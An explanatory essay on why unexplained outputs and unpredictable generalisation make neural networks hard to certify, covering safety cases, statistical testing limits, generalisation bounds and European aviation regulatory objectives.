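# Why unexplained outputs and unpredictable generalisation make neural networks hard to prove safe

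## What a safety case must show about a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, which passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the result on. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer gives the output, for instance the corners of a box around a pedestrian. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them, over many examples with known answers, until the outputs come close to those answers. Developers of safety-related products then usually freeze the weights. After that, the layout of the layers and the weights determine the output for each input.

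Neural networks appeal to engineers most for tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand. Many of these tasks are in cars, aircraft and hospitals, where a wrong output can kill somebody. Before such a product goes into service, its developer has to persuade an assessor that it is safe enough, and in many industries the developer does so with a safety case. In 2003, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York worked out what a safety case would have to establish about a network in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. This was difficult because nobody could explain why a network gave a particular output or predict well how it would behave on inputs outside its training data.

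The target function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network is supposed to compute. For a pedestrian detector, it maps every possible image to the right set of boxes. No one has written this mapping down, and developers have only samples of it, in the form of labelled images. Generalisation is how the network behaves on inputs outside its training samples. The operating domain, which aviation standards call the operational design domain, is the declared set of conditions in which the system may be used, such as city streets in daylight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts what a model does inside that domain as intended behaviour and what it does outside as unintended. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, observes that the European regulator's approach depends on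 how the domain is defined, but that developers get no further guidance on how to define it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows common usage, in which a safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The claims are statements that are either true or false, such as "the detector finds every pedestrian near the crossing". The evidence consists of items such as test results and proofs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and without it the assessor has to guess what the test results are supposed to prove.

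Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines a notation for this. Each claim is called a goal and sits in a rectangle. A parallelogram describes how smaller goals support a larger one, and a circle points to evidence. Other symbols give the context and assumptions. A goal holds only within its context, so a well-supported claim about a detector in daylight does not support the same claim about it at night. The Working Group also points out that drawing an argument in this form does not make it true.

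Kurd and Kelly divide safety arguments into those from testing and analytical ones, a distinction they took from Defence Standard 00-55, the British military standard for safety-related software. Arguments from testing rely on what the software did on the inputs somebody tried. Analytical arguments use the code or the design to show what the software must do on any input. The safety consultancy Adelard ranks deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof, above statistical ones, and statistical ones above appeals to staff skills or to compliance with a quality standard. It counts exhaustive testing as deterministic, which makes sense because testing every possible input is as good as a proof.

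### Tracing a requirement

Analytical arguments about ordinary software depend on people being able to read it. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, a 2002 paper that Kurd and Kelly drew on, asked for three demonstrations: that the safety requirements are complete and accurate, that the software meets them, and that engineers have tracked each one through every stage of development. One of their examples is software that must notice the loss of a rotational speed sensor and then work out the speed from the current to the drive motor. In an ordinary program this comes to a few lines, here much simplified:

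```
# [REQ_123]
if speed_sensor_lost:
    speed = K * motor_current
```

The comment on the first line is the trace. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe it as only a label that an engineer adds by hand, but they explain why it is still useful. If engineers cannot find a requirement for a line, the line may be unnecessary or do something nobody asked for. If they cannot find a line for a requirement, somebody has probably forgotten to implement it. An assessor who doubts REQ_123 can read the line and see what will happen whenever the program registers a lost sensor, including in cases nobody tested.

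Hawkins and colleagues begin with a requirement on the car. When it is 50 metres from a crossing, its pedestrian detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. They turn this into a requirement an engineer can check on a network. Each box the detector draws may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. This is fairly precise, and anyone with labelled images can measure it, but it cannot be traced to any line of code. The network's code multiplies and adds, and much the same code with other weights would read handwriting. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, which Aravantinos and Diehl class as memory values rather than code.

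Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight. A single weight can help compute the outputs for many images, combined at each layer with thousands of others, so no weight is there specifically to implement the 10% rule. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, states that layers, neurons and weights do not represent design choices that anyone can trace back to specific requirements.

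Aravantinos and Diehl attribute this more to the tasks people give neural networks than to the networks themselves. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers refine broad requirements into low-level ones, from which a programmer can write the code without further information. If engineers could do that for "find the pedestrian", they could write the program themselves and would not need a network. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore suggest tracing requirements to the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. This would help an investigator find the source of a fault, but it is a weaker substitute for an assessor because it records how the weights were produced, not what they compute.

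Testers of ordinary software track which parts of the code their tests have run, since a part that no test has reached may hide behaviour nobody has seen. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that a network has been tested thoroughly.

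### The four criteria

Kurd and Kelly drew their criteria as a goal structure in which four goals support a top goal, G1. G1 is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function within its safety-critical context.

- G2: the network's functions "have been correctly mapped". The mapping from inputs to outputs must represent the target function, or a part of it.
- G3: the network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable. This is mainly about networks that go on learning, where an output that used to be valid must not go wrong as the weights change.
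- G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs, a fault being any input outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly treated this one as optional, depending on the application.
- G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the state of the input.

Freezing the weights satisfies most of G3. Components outside the network can help with G4 and G5, for instance by rejecting strange inputs or limiting the outputs. G2 is harder because it concerns what the network itself computes. In discussing G2, Kurd and Kelly wrote that any approach must overcome problems with "the ability of the ANN to explain outputs and generalisation behaviour" (ANN is short for artificial neural network). They set out what a safety case would have to show, but supplied no evidence for any of the goals.

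### Why black-box evidence fell short

Kurd and Kelly discussed both black-box and white-box evidence as ways to argue for G2. Black-box evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, as in sensitivity analysis, where an engineer varies an input and observes how much the output changes. White-box evidence comes from analysing the weights and the computation inside the network. The white-box methods they had in mind work from individual neurons and weights towards a description of the function, for example by extracting readable rules from a trained network. They held that black-box analysis would not be enough to give satisfactory arguments for G2.

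G2 is a claim about every input in some range, but a test campaign yields only a finite list of input–output pairs. Many different functions agree on that list and differ elsewhere. With ordinary software, an engineer can read the code to see which of those functions the program computes. Ten tests of the lost-sensor branch are persuasive because the code shows that the program will treat the eleventh case the same way. Nobody can read a network this way, so ten tests establish its behaviour only in those ten cases.

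Neural networks also make hazard analysis harder. In hazard analysis, engineers examine how each of a system's functions could fail and what the consequences would be. Kurd and Kelly complained that typical networks scatter their behaviour across the weights "in incomprehensible fashion", which leaves no separate functions to examine. They made the same criticism of the methods then used to improve performance. Developers could lower the error on a test set by combining several differently built networks, but nobody could say what function each network performed.

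One objection to Kurd and Kelly's requirements is that they ask for too much. Weaver and colleagues had allowed three ways of showing that a software hazard is acceptable: that it is absent, that its probability is acceptably low, or that something detects and handles it. Only a claim of absence requires knowledge of every input. A developer could try to show that the probability is low with black-box testing, provided there are enough tests and they resemble real use. The objection therefore has some force, at least where a failure would do modest harm. But Kurd and Kelly limited their conclusion to high-criticality applications, for which they wanted arguments from both analysis and testing. The tolerable failure rates in those applications are so low that they are difficult to demonstrate by testing.

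Kurd and Kelly reported that developers had confined neural networks to advisory roles because no one had produced a convincing safety argument. In an advisory role, a person makes the decision, and much of the safety argument can rest on that person.

Aviation still worked much this way in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace function that uses a compact network to recommend cruising altitudes to the pilot. The FAA agreed on a means of certifying it, but only at design assurance level D, near the bottom of a scale that reserves level A for the most critical functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not at first accept machine-learning components at levels A or B. Putting a person in charge is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people come to trust a machine that is usually right. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to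 allow for this automation bias when they rely on a human fallback.

### From "correctly" to "safely"

The follow-up paper, *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007), changes the adverb in G2. The input–output functions must now have been "safely mapped", meaning that engineers have mitigated or controlled the hazards that go with the mapping. A note in the 2003 diagram already said that the network might satisfy the target function only partially. The 2007 paper expands on this, arguing that certification could rest on a "partial-but-safe" network.

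Let *t* be the target function, *f* the network and *D* the operating domain. "Correctly mapped" means that *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*), perhaps within some tolerance, for every input *x* in *D*. "Safely mapped" means that *f*(*x*) is not a hazardous output for any *x* in *D*. A detector that draws a box around a lamp post is incorrect, but it may still be safe if the car only slows down a little. A detector that misses a child is both incorrect and unsafe.

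Kurd, Kelly and Austin conceded that engineers may never be able to show that a network computes the whole target function. Developers turn to training when they cannot write that function out in full, so they have nothing complete to compare the network with. The new claim is weaker, but it relies more on hazard analysis, since a partial function is acceptable only if the engineers have identified and mitigated all the hazards. Both claims must also hold for every *x* in *D*, so showing that no untried image will make the detector miss a child is almost as hard as showing that it is always right.

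### Two obstacles, and how they feed each other

Kurd and Kelly's two difficulties concern different questions. Explanation is about why a network produces an output, even for an input that somebody has already tried. Generalisation is about what the network does on inputs nobody has tried, and someone could know that without knowing why. EASA also treats the two separately. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its "learning assurance" covers errors in the training process and calls for sufficient generalisation, while explainability has its own requirement, with one version for developers and auditors and another for pilots and other users.

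A program's outputs can be fully explained even when its performance on new kinds of input is hard to predict. Suppose a program stores a million labelled images and gives each new image the label of the closest stored one. That stored image completely explains the output, but it doesn't show whether the label is right, and the program could do badly on photographs taken in snow.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), by contrast, deals with a network that replaces precomputed lookup tables. Engineers compare the network with the tables at every point of a discretised input space and store every deviation. The generalisation gap, the difference between the errors measured in testing and the errors that occur in use, is then zero by construction. This is the exhaustive test on Adelard's list, and it is pure black-box evidence that doesn't require anyone to know what any weight does.

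Most networks fall in neither of these classes, and for them each obstacle makes the other worse. Engineers who cannot explain a network do not know which inputs it treats alike, so they cannot tell from a passed test how it will handle the next case. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) named showing how a network arrives at a conclusion as one of the main problems in proving such systems acceptably safe. In their view, people still considered such proof impossible. An explanation would help a great deal, since anyone who knew the rule a network follows could work out its output on a new input and compare that with the requirement.

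A guarantee over all cases would make explanation much less important to the argument for certification, though a pilot might still want to know why a recommendation appeared. Without such a guarantee, the explanation has to support the claim about untried inputs. But the explanation may also fail to generalise, since an account that fits the hundred outputs examined may not fit the next one.

The exhaustive check is impossible for most tasks because it needs a target function that already exists in full, as the lookup tables do, and a set of inputs small enough to enumerate. Even when both exist, the guarantee covers only the grid points, so it carries over to flight only if the system rounds each reading to a grid point or engineers can bound the network's behaviour between grid points. Images have far too many possible forms to check. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible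 brightness levels for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power 1,888 forms, and a car's camera sends far larger pictures many times a second.

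## What tests and statistical bounds can guarantee

Engineers cannot test every image, but they can run the network on a random sample from the conditions of use and count the failures. Probability theory then gives a limit on how often the network fails on the remaining images. This is a weaker claim than Kurd and Kelly's G2 because it allows the network to fail on some inputs. Safety engineers already use such failure rates. For a device that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, they state the probability of failure on demand. For a pedestrian detector, each camera image can count as a demand.

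### How many clean tests it takes

A network that fails on a fraction *p* of all demands passes *n* independent random tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 0.05 or less, engineers who saw no failures in *n* tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the network's failure rate is below *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with this confidence that a network fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes about 3 billion.

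Aviation limits catastrophic failures to roughly one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive this figure from the requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type, which is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so even 1,000 copies of the system running day and night would need more than a century to complete the test. Showing that the system meets the limit with 95% confidence takes three times as long.

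The target for cars is a little easier to test. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a self-driving car ten times safer would have about one. Showing this through road testing alone would take 3 billion miles without a fatal accident, or 1,000 cars driving at 30 miles an hour around the clock for 11 years. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the public will want cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would make the target similar to that for aircraft.

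Two papers from 1993 made software engineers aware of this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also examined two ways around it. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they too require an enormous amount of testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. The versions' small failure probabilities multiply together only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can establish that by experiment at such low rates. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also considered appeals to good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to validate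 the most critical systems.

In practice, even 30,000 independent tests without a failure are hard to get. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but pictures from one drive in the same light are not independent. Testers also have to judge correctly whether the network passed each test. If one image in 1,000 is mislabelled, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, and testers will have to investigate each apparent failure.

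If a test reveals a genuine failure and the engineers leave the network unchanged, the requirement rises from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. If they retrain the network to fix the failure, its weights change and the count goes back to zero. Rounding the weights to fit the onboard computer has a similar effect. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development computers to the aircraft.

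### What knowledge of the design adds

Regulators certify aircraft software, and its safety record supports their decisions. Tests alone would not justify certification, so engineers also rely on their knowledge of the design.

Suppose nothing is known about a system, so every failure rate seems equally plausible, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing. Averaged over the failure rates that remain plausible, its chance of surviving another *n* hours is one half, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as the best available prediction in the absence of other information. The same calculation gives a one in 11 chance that it survives another 10*n* hours.

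Ordinary critical software comes with other information. Engineers have traced its requirements, reviewed the code and perhaps proved parts of it correct, and so they may be 95% confident that it has no faults at all. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining that confidence with test results. Call the confidence θ. Nobody has to say how often the program would fail if it did have a fault, because the calculation takes whichever failure rate is worst for the prediction. If *x* is the chance that a faulty program gets through the first *n* hours, then the chance of getting through another 10*n*, after *n* clean hours, is

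```
(θ + (1 − θ) × x^11) / (θ + (1 − θ) × x)
```

The tests would have exposed a fault that causes frequent failures (*x* nearly 0), and the program will probably survive the next 10*n* hours despite a fault that almost never causes one (*x* nearly 1). The worst case is in between. For θ = 95%, it is at *x* ≈ 0.78, where the formula gives a 96% chance of surviving those hours. This matches Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. But most of the 96% comes from θ, the confidence before testing that the program had no faults. With θ at 50%, the same tests give only 60%.

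Bloomfield and Rushby use the tenfold multiplier to put a system into service in stages. A new aircraft type has few copies flying in its first year, so its makers may need confidence for only about 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can provide. A first year without failures then supports a claim about the second. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it relies on tests and accumulated experience alone, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby he accepts it where the engineers had good reason for confidence at the start. Passengers in the first year still carry more risk than later ones.

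It is hard to say where engineers would get their confidence, θ, that a neural network's failure rate is no higher than some small value, ε. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) tried to answer this in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They define a classifier's generalisation error as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong. This is the same as the probability of failure on demand, so machine-learning evidence can be used in a conventional reliability argument. The argument does not require engineers to believe that the network is perfect. They build up their confidence from what they did at each stage of development, then test it against data from operation.

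Suppose the required rate is one failure in 10,000 demands, and the engineers are 90% confident before testing that the true rate is at most one in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the network fails either exactly once in 100,000 demands or just over once in 10,000. About 8,300 tests without a failure then give 95% confidence that the network meets the requirement, compared with 30,000 without prior knowledge. But if the engineers start at 50% confidence, they need almost 33,000 tests, so their prior belief doesn't help. Even a strong prior belief reduces the number of tests only by a constant factor. For a requirement of one in a billion, with 90% prior confidence in one in 10 billion, about 830 million tests are still needed.

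The result therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues point to formal verification of a network's robustness and to bounds on its generalisation error, but they grant that evidence such as robustness around one input cannot justify a claim about the whole system. They also divide the error into parts. Choosing a better architecture reduces one part, and training better within that architecture reduces another. Engineers cannot reduce a third part, the Bayes error, because some inputs have no single right answer, as when two people label the same image differently. Zhao and colleagues want developers to aim for a "possible perfect" network, by analogy with fault-free software. But if the Bayes error is one in 1,000, no amount of work on the network will bring the measured failure rate below that. Engineers would have to redefine the task to exclude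 ambiguous images, or rely on another part of the system for a second judgement.

### Which inputs fail

Even an undisputed failure rate is an average over all demands. Suppose one image in 20,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, and a detector misses all of these people but gets everything else right. It would be true to claim that the detector fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The detector also has about a 22% chance of passing 30,000 random tests without a failure, because a sample of that size will often contain no wheelchairs.

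An engineer who finds a wrong value of K in the lost-sensor branch from the previous section knows at once which cases it affects. Engineers can't tell this from a network's weights, so the only remedy within testing is to divide the operating domain into groups and test each one. Running 30,000 tests without a failure for each of 50 combinations of weather, light and type of road user would take 1.5 million tests, and the network may still fail in a combination that nobody listed.

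Zhao and colleagues' definition also gives a box wrongly drawn around a lamp post the same weight as a missed child. Engineers can count only dangerous errors, but they then need a hazard analysis to decide which errors are dangerous, and the resulting error rate is still an average.

### Guarantees from the training data

A generalisation bound needs no test set, which is attractive because labelled images are expensive and developers would rather use them for training than testing. It puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap, but there is a small probability δ that the data were unlucky and the limit is wrong.

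Test data that played no part in training give a simple, tight bound on a network's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true error exceeds the error measured on *N* such images by at most √(ln(1/δ) / (2*N*)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, that is 1.2 percentage points. The bound does not depend on the number of weights.

Training data cannot serve in the same way, because the training algorithm chose the weights to fit them. A program that stores a million labelled images makes no mistakes on them, but this is no evidence of how it will perform on other images. Test data lose their value in the same way if developers use them to choose between networks. If 20 networks each have a true failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, each has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least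 one of them passes is about 64%, assuming their failures are independent. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

A guarantee from training data therefore has to hold for every network that training could have produced. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how the gap between error on training data and error on new data depends on the capacity of this family of networks, now called its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines that divide a sheet of paper into two differently labelled sides can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row. No four points allow all 16, so the capacity is three. A family that can fit any labels would have fitted the training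 data even if the labels were nonsense, so a good fit does not show that a network will work on new data.

EASA prints one form of the resulting bound in its concept paper on machine learning, where *d* is the capacity and *N* the number of training examples:

```
gap < sqrt( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )
```

The first term is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways the family can label the data. The gap shrinks with more data and grows with more capacity. In common networks, capacity grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a capacity of 1 million is small by current standards. With δ = 0.05, the formula compares with a fresh test set of the same size as follows.

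| Examples | Gap from the VC formula, capacity 1 million | Gap from a fresh test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 | 0.0012 |
| 10 million | 0.55 | 0.0004 |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.0001 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

A gap of 0.83 means that a network with no training errors might be wrong on 83% of new inputs. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion training examples, while a fresh test set gives a gap that small with 15,000 examples.

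The formula makes sense only when the examples outnumber the capacity. For half a million examples and a capacity of 1 million, the logarithm of 2*N*/*d* is zero and the printed formula gives a gap of about 0.002, which is absurdly small for a network with that much capacity. Vapnik's textbook version has an extra term that prevents this, and it gives a gap of 1.30 for 1 million examples at the same capacity. That bound is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1.

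### Why the classical bounds are so loose

Real networks generalise far better than these figures suggest. An experiment in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, shows why the bounds miss this. They trained a network of about 1.6 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The network fitted all of them and classified more than 85% of new pictures correctly. When they retrained the same kind of network with random labels, it fitted all of those too, but it was right on only about 10% of new pictures, the rate expected from guessing.

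Two training runs used the same architecture, training algorithm and number of examples, but the generalisation gap was under 0.15 in one and about 0.9 in the other. A bound that depends only on these three things has to cover both runs, so it cannot be below about 0.9. A tighter bound must also depend on the particular data or the trained network.

One way to do that is to count only the networks that the training algorithm would produce from realistic data, which might be a much smaller family. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019) that even this can fail. Uniform convergence, the requirement behind the VC bound, means that measured error is close to true error for every network in the family at once. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies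 on, and it does well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network got nearly all of these points wrong. The moved points are as likely a data set as the original ones, so this good network has an error near 1 on some plausible samples. A uniform guarantee has to allow for such samples, so in their constructions its bound on the gap between measured and true error is close to 1, although the true error is tiny.

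This result shows that in some settings the bounds are loose because they require uniform convergence, so counting networks more cleverly would not remove the looseness. It does not rule out every bound.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") starts from a probability distribution over networks, the prior, which the developer must fix before seeing the training data. Training then yields a second distribution, concentrated on networks that fit the data. A quantity known as the KL divergence measures how far the second has moved from the first. For a network drawn at random from the second distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

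```
error in use ≤ training error + sqrt( (KL + ln(2 × sqrt(N)/δ)) / (2N) )
```

The guaranteed gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data is small if the trained weights stay close to a guess the developer made in advance. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method on networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. They guaranteed error rates between about 16% and 22%, while the measured error was about 3%. These were among the first useful bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples.

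Compression bounds follow the same logic with a prior that favours networks with a short description. If a network's description takes *C* bits, *C* × ln 2 replaces the KL divergence. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, and with a million examples the bound on the gap is 3.3, which is vacuous. If engineers can find a network that does the same task in 100,000 bits, the bound is 0.19. The guarantee covers the compressed network, and it applies to the original only to the extent that the original behaves the same.

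The largest models are language models, which compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers usually bound their average loss in bits. A loss of *b* bits means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in 2 to the power *b*, so lower is better. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures capacity by the number of features active inside the model, about 10,000, instead of its billions of weights. The paper obtains these results with 200,000 calibration samples.

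| Model | Blind guessing | Guaranteed loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.6 bits | 14.8 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 bits | 13.6 bits | 6.4 bits |

Both bounds are better than guessing, so researchers call them "non-vacuous". The bound for Gemma-2B guarantees that the model typically gives the right token a probability of at least one in about 12,000, while the measured figure is about one in 86. With only 32,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing. In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reached a tighter bound of about 12 bits for a model of GPT-2's size by training it in compressed form, but that still corresponds to a probability of only one in about 4,000.

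Bounds are more useful when developers take a large model as given and train only a small part. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the case where developers choose a model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. A prompt of 20 tokens, each one of 256,000 possible, takes about 360 bits to specify, and with 1,000 labelled examples the compression formula gives a gap of 0.36. A prior that gives high probability to prompts that read like ordinary sentences can reduce the number of bits. If it reduces them to 60, the gap falls to 0.15. The prior still has to be independent of the examples, which is hard to guarantee if it comes from a language model whose training data may have included them.

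*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) compares its bounds with older ones that depend on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. On a small synthetic data set, the new bounds are consistently tighter than the older ones that have been proved. They also remain valid and reasonably tight for a small classifier trained on top of a language model to separate hateful tweets from others. Researchers are also trying to bound what models gain from trial-and-error training on tasks that a program can mark (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

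Tight bounds therefore exist for small trained parts and loose ones for whole models, but none comes near the rates in the first part of this section. A compression bound could bring the gap down to one in 10,000 with a million examples only if the network could be described in less than one bit. Even Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't involve describing a network, can't bring the gap below 0.0012 with that many examples. A developer who wants a very low rate has to use the rule of three, which gives a tighter bound because it applies only when there are no failures.

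### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

EASA asks aircraft developers for generalisation bounds in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. Objective LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under LM-09, the applicant should also measure the final performance on a test set and explain any divergence from the metrics behind the bound. Under LM-14, the applicant should use the test set to verify the bound. The concept paper is an early guide to what EASA is likely to expect, not a binding rule.

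In its explanatory text under LM-04, EASA gives the VC formula but says that for large models such as neural networks the resulting values are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on model complexity but need a large test set in addition to the training set.

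For most applicants this turns LM-04 into a requirement for a good held-out test, so the testing arithmetic applies. Relying on tests also fits EASA's decision to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate the lower assurance levels with failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million, which call for between 3,000 and 3 million clean tests. Running 3 million tests is expensive but possible, whereas running 3 billion is not.

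EASA also commissioned research on the problem through its Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which ran for two years with European Union funding. According to EASA (2024), Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. The project's three subjects were generalisation guarantees, representative data and robustness. The first findings went into Issue 02, and EASA intended the final report to support its rulemaking.

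The first formal proposal of that rulemaking, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and contains EASA's first proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA described the proposed requirements to a trade publication, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Organisations must define the operating domain and show that training, validation and test data represent it accurately. They must keep the data sets independent, verify performance and robustness, and monitor the system in service. Systems must not keep learning in operation, and EASA will at first limit how critical they can be. EASA did not mention numerical bounds, but it was only summarising the proposal.

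EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extended the scope to further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* compares the objectives of Issue 02 with a newer set, apparently that of Proposed Issue 03. According to the paper, the newer set has one objective for a bound that applicants state in advance and another, SU-LM-14, for generalisation that they verify afterwards. It judges that bounds from statistical learning theory are still too loose to meet the first objective for large neural networks. The paper's own method, which checks every point of a lookup table, meets the second.

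Splitting the objective makes sense because it separates what theory can guarantee about a network from what measurement has established. But it gives the developer of a camera-based system no new way to meet the first part. In a September 2026 paper, EASA (2026) advised aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask applicants, among other things, how they have verified that their model generalises. The paper did not prescribe a number or a method for this.

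### The assumption behind all of these guarantees

Every guarantee in this section, from the rule of three to the PAC-Bayes bound, assumes that data in use come from the same distribution as the sample, with each kind of input turning up in the same proportions. Hoeffding's inequality and the VC bound assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues use it, assumes a frozen system in an unchanging environment, and they call changes in the pattern of use a major challenge for every argument from field testing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that extrapolating from tests of ordinary software also means assuming that the future will be like the past.

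The assumption has to hold very closely to support a claim of a very low failure rate. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from conditions that the test set never sampled, such as a new kind of street lighting, and the network fails on all of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least one in 1,000, however many tests it has passed. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, engineers would need separate evidence that unsampled conditions make up less than one image in 10,000, or that the network handles most of those images correctly.

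More tests from the same source cannot supply that evidence, since they leave out the same conditions. A tighter bound doesn't help either, because its proof starts from the same assumption. Cima and colleagues therefore treat checking that inputs in flight match the distribution identified during development as a prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. Engineers need a component that does this check during flight, and they must show that it works too.

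## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on photographs in which everyone who crosses the road uses a zebra crossing, and every zebra crossing has somebody on it. One network could learn to detect people and another to detect stripes. They would give the same answer on every training photograph and on every test photograph from the same collection, however large the test. If someone crosses where the paint has worn away, only the network that detects people will warn the driver.

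### Why the data leave the choice open

The smallest network with this problem has two inputs and two weights. Let *x₁* be 1 if the picture contains a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x₂* be the same for stripes. The network computes *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* and warns if the result is above 0.5. *x₁* and *x₂* are equal for every training picture, so any two weights that add up to 1 give exactly the right output on all of them.

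Training alone does not determine which of these pairs of weights the network ends up with. At each step, the algorithm adjusts each weight in proportion to the network's error multiplied by that weight's input. Since the two inputs are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

| Starting weights (person, stripes) | Weights after training | Output for a person without stripes |
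|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and −0.1 | 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 (warning) |
| −0.1 and 0.9 | 0.0 and 1.0 | 0.0 (no warning) |

Both trained networks fit the training data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would change neither, so the data do not determine which function a network learns. Here that depends on the random initialisation. In larger networks it also depends on the architecture and the training settings.

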